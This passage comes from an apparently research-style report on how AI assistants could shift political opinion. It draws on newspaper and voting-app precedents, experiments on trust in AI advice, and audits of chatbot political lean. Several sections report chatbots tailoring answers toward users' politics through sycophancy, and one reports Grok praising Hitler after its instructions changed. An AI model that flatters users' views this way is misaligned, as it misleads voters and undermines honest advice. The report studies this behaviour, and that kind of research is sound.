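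The Sun seems to have moved votes both when it switched to Blair's Labour Party and when it returned to the Conservatives in 2010, but neither switch appears to have changed its readers' underlying political attitudes. The Sun's coverage of Blair's campaign praised his leadership and mostly ignored policy, which makes it more like a cue than an argument, though Ladd and Lenz could not separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the tone of the news.

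### A newspaper that a city stopped reading

The Sun may have had a deeper influence on opinions about Europe. In April 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The Sun falsely blamed the supporters and accused them of robbing the dead. People across Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, stopped buying the paper, and the boycott continues. More than 30 years later, one newsagent told researchers that nobody in the city touched it.

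The Sun was also Britain's most widely read opponent of European integration. In a sample of its editorials on the subject from 1996 to 2016, 92% were negative, compared with 10% in its main rival, the Daily Mirror. The boycott had nothing to do with Europe, so Foos and Bischof (2022) used it in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* to study what happens when people lose a political source for a non-political reason. They compared changes in opinion on Merseyside with changes in the rest of northern England, using yearly surveys up to 2004.

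The share of Merseyside respondents who said they read The Sun fell from 18% to 7%, while readership elsewhere in the North did not change. Support for leaving the European Union fell by 11 points relative to the rest of the North in the preferred analysis, and by 7 to 17 points in other analyses. The fall was largest among unskilled and semiskilled workers, who had been the most likely to read The Sun. In the 2016 referendum, Merseyside's vote to leave was 8 to 9 points lower than expected from its 1975 vote and the trend in other northern areas.

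Former readers alone are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Readership and support for leaving both fell by about 11 points, so if only former readers had changed their minds, nearly all of them would have had to stop supporting withdrawal. Some occasional readers of The Sun may also have changed their minds, and former readers may have influenced their families and friends. Other local causes could have contributed too, although Foos and Bischof present evidence against several, including extra European funding, which arrived only after most of the fall in support for leaving. The surveys included only 908 people from Merseyside over two decades, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

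Foos and Bischof think The Sun was persuasive partly because people bought it for sport and celebrity news. These readers see the paper's political coverage anyway, and their political views tend to be less settled than those of people who seek such coverage out. Assistants could become persuasive in a similar way, since someone who has relied on a chatbot for months to fix spreadsheets and plan meals may also trust its answer about a ballot measure. The boycott also suggests that a scandal over medical advice or privacy might reduce an assistant's political influence by driving users away.

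The Sun's campaign lasted for decades, and for much of that time few readers heard the other side. Short exposure to a newspaper can have much less influence. Foos and Bischof cite a field experiment that gave randomly chosen people subscriptions to the Washington Post or the Washington Times and found no effect on their stated opinions, including those about the Iraq War, which was already a prominent issue.

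### A separate answer for each voter

Television and newspapers gave the same content to their whole audience. Voting advice applications, which predate AI assistants, tailor their answers to each user. These websites and apps ask voters for their views on a list of policies and rank parties or candidates by how closely they match those views. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat recorded 15.7 million sessions before the 2017 federal election, in which 61.7 million people could vote.

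*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, 2021) combined 22 studies from nine countries. Overall, users of the applications had 87% higher odds of voting and 44% higher odds of changing their vote choice. But people who use these tools are already more interested in politics. In the experiments, which assigned or encouraged use at random, the estimates fell to 24% for turnout and 4% for vote choice, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. If 20% of voters would have changed parties anyway, a 4% increase in the odds would bring that to 20.6%. Studies that compare people who ask AI assistants about politics with people who don't could exaggerate the assistants' effect in the same way.

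Most of those experiments were too small to detect modest effects. Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, ran a larger one with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before the 2024 European Parliament election. They invited half the participants to use an application, and about 40% of those invited did. The invitation had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or how often people switched parties, and no political camp gained votes.

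Frese and colleagues did find that when one party only narrowly beat another to first place, ranking first raised its chance of getting the user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. They interpret this as evidence that the tool helps people make better-informed choices. But two parties with almost equal scores suit the user almost equally well, so the increase is better evidence that the label "best match" works as a cue.

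In the earlier source-following model, an application like this has s close to 1 and c close to zero, because its answer follows the user's own views and adds no position of its own. The model therefore predicts no change in the average or spread of opinion, however many people use the application. The Swiss evidence fits this reasonably well. The application smartvote became available in different cantons at different times, and *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) found that voters split their ballots more often once they had it, but no party seemed to benefit.

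Walder, Fivaz and Schwarz (2026), in *Voting Advice Applications and Their Impact on Ideological and Affective Polarization*, came closer to measuring spread. They expected smartvote, a voting advice application, to draw voters toward the center because its first 20 recommendations included candidates from seven parties on average. Before the 2023 Swiss election, they randomly invited 1,727 of 2,573 survey respondents to use it. They then compared the party each person had intended to vote for with the party they chose, measuring how far each was from the center. Users moved slightly toward the center relative to non-users, but the difference was not statistically significant, and being invited had no clear effect.

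Assistants can work like voting advice applications when users state their views and ask for a match, as the liberal in Los Angeles and the libertarian in Atlanta did. But these applications cannot recommend anyone until the user has answered their questions. An assistant can respond to a voter who gives no views. That answer isn't based on the voter's opinions, so if many voters ask in the same way, they may all get much the same advice, as readers of The Sun did in 1997.

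## Do people treat an AI assistant as a source worth following?

People may give weight to an assistant's advice because they find its reasons convincing or because they trust the assistant. Influence that depends on trust is easier to lose, since a partisan attack can ruin the assistant's reputation even if its answers stay the same.

### Advice on questions with right answers

The most detailed evidence on how far people rely on AI advice comes from non-political questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments using two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. People got these questions right about half the time. Participants answered the questions alone, received advice on five of them, and then answered those five again. The advisor was usually an AI model, and the researchers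 told it which answer to argue for.

On the first four questions, a "helpful" advisor always defended the correct answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. On the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants switched to the advisor's answer.

| Experiment and type of advice | Did participants learn the correct answers as they went? | Helpful advisor | Mixed advisor | Unhelpful advisor |
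|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation with AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation with AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation with AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversation with AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare answer from AI | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare answer from AI | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: conversation with AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: conversation with a person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

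In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one they were most confident about and had answered correctly, so the advisor had to talk them out of a right answer. That probably explains much of the drop between the second and third experiments.

Participants learned to distrust a bad advisor only if they saw the correct answers. When they didn't see the answers, they found an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row about as convincing as one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues note that political questions may never be settled, so this kind of feedback is often missing. For example, a voter who takes a chatbot's advice on a bond measure may never find out whether the advice was good.

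Trust in the AI also started high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI on the first question switched to its answer, before it had a track record. When the advisor was another participant, 50% switched. A good record then raised trust in the AI far more than trust in human advisors. All the questions were of the same general kind, so these experiments can't show whether trust earned on everyday tasks carries over to political advice.

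The AI's lead over human advisors doesn't show that people prefer AI as a source. No one told participants what kind of advisor they had, although 94% of those talking with the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and it may have argued better. About half the participants with a human advisor thought they had an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as those who correctly guessed they had a human.

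Some participants in the third experiment received something closer to a pure cue: a single line from "the LLM Assistant" (LLM stands for large language model) stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. Although they had been confident in a different answer, 17% overall switched to the AI's, compared with 42% after a conversation and about 3% expected by chance.

These results give a rough value for w, the weight that a person gives an answer. Confidence moved 20 points toward the AI's answer after a bare answer and 39 points after a conversation. Complete conversion would have been a move of about 98 points, so w is about 0.2 for the bare answer and 0.4 for the conversation. Both values are probably too high, because people asked again about their most confident answer tend to be a little less confident the second time. No group got a bare answer from a person, so it is unclear how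 much of the 0.2 is specific to AI.

Conversation made the AI more influential, but it also helped people notice when the AI was wrong, whereas bare answers gave them nothing to check. When participants didn't learn the correct answers, an AI they could talk with persuaded them on the first four questions 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, while one that gave only bare answers persuaded them 25% and 32% of the time.

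### A bare verdict on a moral question

Someone who defers to an AI about physics may reasonably think it knows more physics than they do. Most value questions have no correct answer of that kind. Whether a state should borrow for water storage depends partly on how much a voter minds public debt, and an assistant has no special knowledge of that.

The closest test of an AI cue given without an argument on a value question used the dilemma of whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people from a runaway trolley. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 70% of people thought pushing the stranger was right if ChatGPT had advised it and given an argument, compared with 27% if ChatGPT had argued against it. When ChatGPT advised pushing without giving an argument, 77% thought it was right. The difference between 70% and 77% could be due to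 chance, so the argument seems to have added nothing.

This is a large effect for an opinion given without reasons, and it appears to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that reasons and discussion more than doubled the AI's influence. The type of question may explain the difference. Many people are torn about the dilemma, and no fact would settle it, so an argument can add little. People who are torn may also welcome any answer. Advice credited to a human moral advisor had about the same effect as ChatGPT's, which suggests that people were responding to advice in general. A ballot measure is between the two kinds of question, because it involves both facts about costs and a judgment about what is worth paying for.

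No published experiment appears to have compared the effect of an assistant's position on a policy, given without arguments, with the effect of a party's position on the same policy, so the relative strength of AI and party cues is unknown. *Ad Machina*, a 2024 survey experiment with about 2,500 Americans, examined a different question: who people want to make government decisions. Its hypothesis is that people prefer their own party's politicians to AI, but are more willing to hand decisions to AI when the other party is in power. Even if that is right, people could prefer AI to the other party's politicians without adopting the AI's opinions.

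### What the AI label adds to a political message

Researchers studying political messages have mostly kept the text the same and changed the name of its author. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

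The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the AI label to an unlabeled message changed this by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Messages with the AI label moved support 1.04 points less than those with the human label, but that difference could also be due to chance. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

Most of this influence therefore came from the message. Cues should matter most on unfamiliar issues like these, so the result is more surprising. However, both labels used the word "expert", so participants may have trusted an expert AI as much as a human expert rather than ignored the source. Unlabeled messages also weren't free of source effects, since 31% of their readers assumed an AI wrote them and 39% assumed a person did.

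Experiments with conversations give similar results, with some advantage for advisors believed to be human experts. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes a study in which everyone talked with ChatGPT about a false or unsupported political belief, but some thought they were talking with a human expert or a layperson. Believing the advisor was an expert made the conversation more persuasive, while knowing it was ChatGPT did not. The study's abstract, *Artificial Influence?*, adds that seeing AI as objective and knowledgeable made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded people. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarizes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought it was human.

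The AI label does seem to help when a message argues against the reader's position. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read the same text arguing against their own position. Those who thought an AI had written it were more open to it than those who thought a person had. They were also more willing to share the arguments and look for more information, and in one experiment they felt less hostile toward the other side. Tormala attributes this to people seeing AI as well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade them.

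These findings are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues because the studies compare AI with different human sources. A neutral policy expert is already credible, so replacing that expert with an AI gains nothing. A person arguing for the other side is much less credible, but people may listen to an AI making the same case. This would help opinions converge, since an assistant could bring people arguments that they would dismiss from a political opponent. However, most of the outcomes that Walsh describes concern openness to an argument rather than acceptance of it.

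People don't seem to think less critically about a comment when it is labeled as AI-written. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of online comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalization. On a 5-point scale, participants gave the faulty comments an average of 3.35 when the label named a human author, 2.53 when it named an AI, and 2.40 when there was no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. Participants also finished about three minutes sooner, on average, when the label named a human author, with or without AI help, which suggests that they checked the comments less carefully.

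If the same happens with politics, readers will be less critical of bad arguments attributed to a person than of those attributed to an AI. But Nahar and colleagues used politically neutral topics and introduced participants to logical fallacies beforehand. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home has no such prompt to look for errors.

An assistant can also persuade people just by writing well, without any source effect. In Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, 4,955 Americans read messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and claims of rigged elections. On average, messages by OpenAI's GPT-4 were 2 to 3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale than those by professional political consultants. Some of GPT-4's messages imitated a party's language without naming the party, which is evidently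 a poor substitute for naming it. Overall, these messages were not detectably more persuasive to that party's supporters than to its opponents, and readers recognized the intended party only 46% of the time.

### Warnings about bias and motives

If people follow assistants partly because they seem neutral, attacks on that neutrality should weaken their influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They discussed it with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

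Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party. Others read the same warning along with details linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale among people who got no warning, 0.93 after the first warning and 0.86 after the second. The second warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%).

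Fewer people changed their minds completely, too. Among those who had strongly held the mistaken view, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% did after the stronger warning. Participants who got the stronger warning also wrote and argued more, as one would expect from Zaller's account. Still, nearly three-quarters of the average effect persisted, which fits Tappin and colleagues' finding that partisans remain open to arguments.

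A brief warning about AI in general can have a larger effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with an AI instructed to change their views on housing or another political topic. Some first read a short notice that AI models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the AI would argue added no detectable protection.

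DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and it had no detectable effect. The two studies used different topics and models, but the wording may explain the contrast. This warning described an imperfect tool, while the other notice suggested that the tool might have a motive. People may tolerate imperfection in an assistant but resist one they suspect of having a motive, which would fit Lupia and McCubbins's model.

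Polling people on whether they trust AI would be a poor way to find out how much weight they give to a particular answer. Orchinik and Rand's notice halved the AI's influence without significantly lowering trust in generative AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who trusted AI more beforehand did not respond differently to the partisan warnings.

### From one shared source to several rivals

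Voters can see an assistant as neutral even during an election campaign. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. People who used a purpose-built chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and also reported warmer feelings toward the other party's supporters.

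That reputation may be harder for general-purpose assistants to keep. DiGiuseppe and Robison recount that Donald Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", Elon Musk has blamed its training data for a left-wing bias, and some left-wing organizers have urged people to quit ChatGPT. A company can also look hostile to both sides at once. The preprint of the same study, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), gives the text of the stronger warning, for which the researchers used only factual information. Republicans read that Altman had compared Trump to Hitler and donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

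Distrust and rivalry would affect public opinion differently. In the earlier example of two equally large parties, suppose everyone consults an assistant and normally gives its answer a weight of 0.1.

| | Party averages | Partisan gap | SD inside each party | SD of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 and 60 | 20 | 15 | 18.0 |
| One assistant at 50, which both parties trust | 41 and 59 | 18 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
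| The same assistant, but the first party gives it 28% less weight | 40.7 and 59 | 18.3 | 13.9 and 13.5 | 16.5 |
| Each party uses its own assistant, at 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 | 20 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| Each party uses its own assistant, at 30 and 70 | 39 and 61 | 22 | 13.5 | 17.4 |

If one party's supporters discount a shared assistant by as much as DiGiuseppe and Robison measured, opinions still converge almost as much as they would without the discount. If each party adopts its own assistant instead, supporters of the same party become more alike, but the parties stay as far apart as they were, or move further apart if the assistants take stronger positions than the average supporter. The standard deviation of everyone's opinions falls even in the last row, where the gap between the parties grows.

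For this to happen, people would have to choose assistants by their politics, and the assistants would have to give different answers. Persuasion experiments provide little evidence on whether people would choose this way, because they assign people to a chatbot. But the partisan warnings also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and outside an experiment such people could switch to a rival or stop asking. Gallegos and colleagues raise the possibility that particular assistants will develop partisan content or partisan user bases, in which case the assistant's name could matter even though the label "AI" does not. Such reputations were still weak at the start of 2026. Most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who had seen no warning had no strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics.

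## Do assistants give everyone the same political answer?

Political answers could differ because rival assistants lean in different directions, or because one assistant adjusts what it says to the person asking.

### Agreement between assistants

On most tests, assistants lean somewhat left of center, but by very different amounts. In mid-2026 the Washington Post tested whether popular chatbots gave balanced answers to controversial political questions (Hindi, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side in 80% of its answers, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and gave both sides in the other 93%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative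 principles", gave left-leaning answers twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. ChatGPT and Gemini users would therefore often get different answers, but rarely opposite ones.

An assistant's apparent political position also depends on the test. Timoneda cites a study in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a well-known questionnaire, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* cautions that such questionnaires oversimplify people's beliefs.

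In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times examined which way chatbots steer a conversation. Language models played users and discussed 61 topics from a large American survey with each chatbot, according to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*. Half of these simulated users had personas with the beliefs of real Americans, and half had no political background. Grok steered users toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them toward the center-left by similar amounts. All four chatbots pulled hardliners on both sides toward the center, even when they had information about the user's politics.

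The method produces part of the shift toward moderate views. According to a critique in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of their starting opinion (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%). This assumes w = 0.2 in the source-following model, so any reply less extreme than the user's view makes the calculated opinion more moderate. The analysis therefore can't show that real people become more moderate. It does provide some evidence about the replies. They were on average less extreme than the hardliners' views, so the chatbots must have tailored them less than one-for-one to users' opinions.

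University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that all the tested models placed themselves at or to the left of the political center. The researchers also created fictional voters from real candidates' answers to an election quiz and asked the models to recommend a party to each. The models recommended three parties far more often than the rest: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the center and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats, all on the right or center-right, as a first choice. If many right-wing voters followed such advice, they would become more alike without moving closer to left-wing voters.

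Assistants also share a preference for existing policies, which has little to do with left and right. Researchers at the University of Waterloo gave six chatbots policy dilemmas, such as whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration if this slightly reduced emissions savings. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that the chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when the same trade-off came as a new proposal. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers.

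This lean could make opinions more alike among people who live under the same laws but widen differences between places with different laws. If one state requires turbines to pause and its neighbor doesn't, an assistant would tend to defend the rule in the first state and advise against adopting it in the second.

Assistants agree less often about specific claims. On X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity, another AI service, under a post and ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* examined 1.67 million such requests from 2025, though *Fact-check?* (2026) later put the count at 1,555,275. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated it true and the other false. Many of these posts may be hard to judge. In *Fact-check?*, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time on a sample of 188 posts, while the professionals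 agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

The same data show early signs of the partisan sorting described in the previous section. People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but not to Perplexity's.

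### Agreement between users of one assistant

The most realistic test of tailoring, reported in CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), used people's own ChatGPT accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same kinds of election questions through each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions in each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. Two AI judges, which could not see the memory setting, then rated each answer's slant from −3 (most pro-Democratic) to +3 (most pro-Republican).

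With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. The slant came from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice.

This is very little tailoring. The 0.10 SD is slightly less than 0.1 points on the judges' scale, so memory moved the answers given to Democrats and Republicans apart by about 0.17 points. If the two groups' own opinions were 3 points apart on that scale, which is only a guess, memory would add about 0.06 to s, the measure of how far answers follow the user's opinion.

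However, these preliminary results cover only tailoring that comes from memory. The researchers wrote the questions, while real users choose their own words and often state their views when they ask.

Assistants adapt much more when users reveal their politics during the conversation. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models with political personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the persona. Tailoring was strongest for the most extreme personas. But the 60–90% figure measures how often the chatbots moved toward the user, not how far, so s could still be low.

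Timoneda measured how much answers differed between users with different positions, using 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In each conversation, a user revealed a position through small talk, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for a clear answer. The table gives average answers on abortion, from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and on climate change, where 10 is the scientific consensus. The averages leave out refusals, which here include even-handed answers that took no position.

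| System | Abortion: answers refused | Abortion: lowest and highest average for any user group | Climate: strong skeptics and strong accepters of the science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 | 9.98 and 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 | 9.97 and 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 | 9.97 and 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 | 6.78 and 8.35 |
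| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | – (few answers, mostly moderate) | 9.82 and 9.94 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | – | 9.47 and 10.00 |

On climate change, five of the six systems gave skeptics almost the same answer as everyone else. On abortion, every system that answered often enough to compare shifted its answers toward the user's view. If the strongest conservatives and liberals hold views of 0 and 10, then s, the change in a system's answer for each one-point change in the user's view, is about 0.17 for Mistral, 0.36 for GPT, 0.40 for Grok and 0.81 for DeepSeek. If their views are closer to 1 and 9, DeepSeek's answers change by about as much as users' views do.

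A system can show users its political lean even when it refuses direct questions. DeepSeek refused about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but it had responded to the user's opinions earlier in the conversation. By the last of these replies, it averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals. Refusals can also depend on the user. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

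The largest shifts come from tests that tell a model the user's politics outright. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) had 21 models rate 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. In some runs, they told the model in its instructions that the user identified with the left or the right. All 21 models moved toward the user's side, and most switched from the left of the scale to the right when the user was right-wing. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models. They were largest on the economy and security and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions.

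This test probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary use. The models had to choose one of five ratings, with no room to explain, and a model may treat a line in its instructions about the user's politics as an instruction to adapt. An answer can also cross the middle of the scale without reaching the user's own position.

Models can respond differently to a user's political identity than to the user's opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas, adding a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Some models' answers shifted more with the description and others' with the opinion, so a model that shifts little with one may still shift with the other. When a prompt included both, the shift was generally smaller than the two separate shifts added together.

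### What tests through developer interfaces miss

Most audits send questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly, rather than through the apps that the public uses. This is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it usually leaves out the app's standing instructions, its memory and any system that routes sensitive questions to a different model. Timoneda used APIs for the commercial models, and Soares and colleagues used them throughout.

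Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, directly compared the API with the chat app in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and research assistants graded the replies of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 for sycophancy, escalation and similar behavior. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of this behavior through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. An earlier test of ChatGPT-5 had produced the opposite result because the API version changed so much in two months.

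Those conversations were not about party politics. A larger comparison also found differences in sycophancy between apps and APIs. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models pairs of stories about personal conflicts, in which the second story reversed who was in the wrong. They counted a model as sycophantic if it took the storyteller's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, and a version of Gemini 3 Flash did so 19 points more often. Across their tests, adding an approximate copy of each app's standing instructions to the API requests barely reduced the difference in scores between the app and the API.

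An API audit can therefore understate or overstate tailoring, with no simple way to correct for the error. This makes the Princeton design especially valuable, although the small effect measured with it applies only to ChatGPT and to one kind of tailoring.

### Why answers are alike and why they vary

Companies train their models on much of the same text. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds that researchers move between the main companies and take similar training practices with them. It also argues that the training text leans liberal, which would explain why xAI has found it hard to move Grok to the right.

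Later training may matter more for the political lean. In an early study, *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, and most scored left of center. Five base models, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, did not clearly lean left. Their answers were too incoherent to show whether later training caused the lean, but Rozado also found that a modest amount of further training on political text could move a model to a chosen part of the spectrum.

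Much of this later training relies on human ratings. A model writes several answers to the same question, people rank them, and the company trains the model to produce answers like the highest-ranked ones. If the company tells raters to reward balance or expert consensus, the answers all users get shift in the same direction. But raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with its users. The same process can thus increase both the part of an answer that all users share and the part tailored to each user. La Banca reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) that Soares and colleagues found no significant relationship between model size and tailoring, and that they suspect training methods matter more.

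Standing instructions can change an assistant's answers for all its users at once. In 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company withdrew many of the changes. Instructions may have less effect on how much an assistant tailors its answers to each user. When Fu and colleagues told models to adopt a political persona, the models' starting positions changed, but how much they followed the user changed much less. In the source-following model, instructions of this kind mainly affect c and leave s about the same.

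A new release can change both. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, Grok 3 gave strong liberals an average of 9.2 when it took a position, while Grok 4.3 gave them between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 4.3 still moved toward conservatives. If refusals count as 5, the overall average hardly changed, so an audit that reported only this average would have missed the change.

Memory affects tailoring most directly, because it lets an assistant use what a user said in earlier conversations. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often access the user's name and approximate location.

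### Neutrality tests and rules

Timoneda describes the tests of political neutrality that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts, worded with five slants, and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic asks its own and competing models to argue opposite sides of an issue and checks whether they treat the two sides equally.

Both tests consist of single exchanges, so neither measures how an assistant treats a user whose politics it has inferred over a long conversation. OpenAI's test might detect a model that goes along with a slanted question. But an assistant could appear perfectly even-handed in Anthropic's test however much it tailored its answers to users' politics, as long as it agreed with every liberal and every conservative to the same degree.

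In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which warns that ideological biases in models can distort their output. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* contrasts the order's demand for neutral AI with the Post's findings. The order applies to models that federal agencies buy, so it affects public chatbots only indirectly, for example if a company sells agencies the same model it offers everyone else.

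If every company aimed for the same neutral position, assistants would become more alike, and users would have less reason to choose one by its politics. Rules in other countries could make assistants differ more. China requires AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese assistant could meet that standard and fail the American one.

### Whether the common part is larger

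In the source-following model, tailored answers still narrow differences if s is below 1. The table uses the rough estimates above for two users on opposite sides who each give the assistant's answer a weight of 0.1. Without tailoring, the distance between them would shrink by 10%.

| Case | Estimated s | Distance between the users shrinks by |
|---|---|---|
| Both ask GPT-5.5 about climate change | 0.00 | 10.0% |
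| Both ask ChatGPT about the election, tailoring from memory only | 0.06 | 9.4% |
| Both ask GPT-5.5 about abortion | 0.36 | 6.4% |
| Both ask DeepSeek about abortion | 0.81 | 1.9% |
| The liberal asks GPT-5.5 and the conservative asks Grok about abortion | 0.83 | 1.7% |

In the first three cases, the common part of the answer is clearly larger than the tailored part. The abortion figures assume that the users are at 0 and 10 and that the assistant takes a position, which DeepSeek and Grok seldom did. If the users are at 1 and 9 instead, the convergence in the last two rows disappears.

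The last row shows that sorting can have much the same effect as tailoring. GPT and Grok each shift their answers less than halfway toward the user's opinion, but a liberal who uses one and a conservative who uses the other get answers almost as far apart as their own opinions. For two people who use different assistants, the choice of assistant can matter more than how sycophantic either one is.

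Tailoring is probably weaker on the unfamiliar issues where people are most open to a cue. If a voter has no opinion on a water bond, the assistant has nothing to agree with and would have to guess its answer from the voter's other views. When Timoneda's users asked about gun control after discussing abortion, without having mentioned guns before, only Grok's answers followed the views they had expressed on abortion.

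## How far does a single session with an assistant move opinions?

One session with an assistant can shift average opinion by anywhere from zero to about half a standard deviation, depending mainly on whether the assistant argues for a side. In the best test of ordinary discussion, opinions on familiar issues did not move. The largest shifts in policy opinions come from experiments in which researchers told a model to be persuasive, so they are best treated as an upper bound for everyday use.

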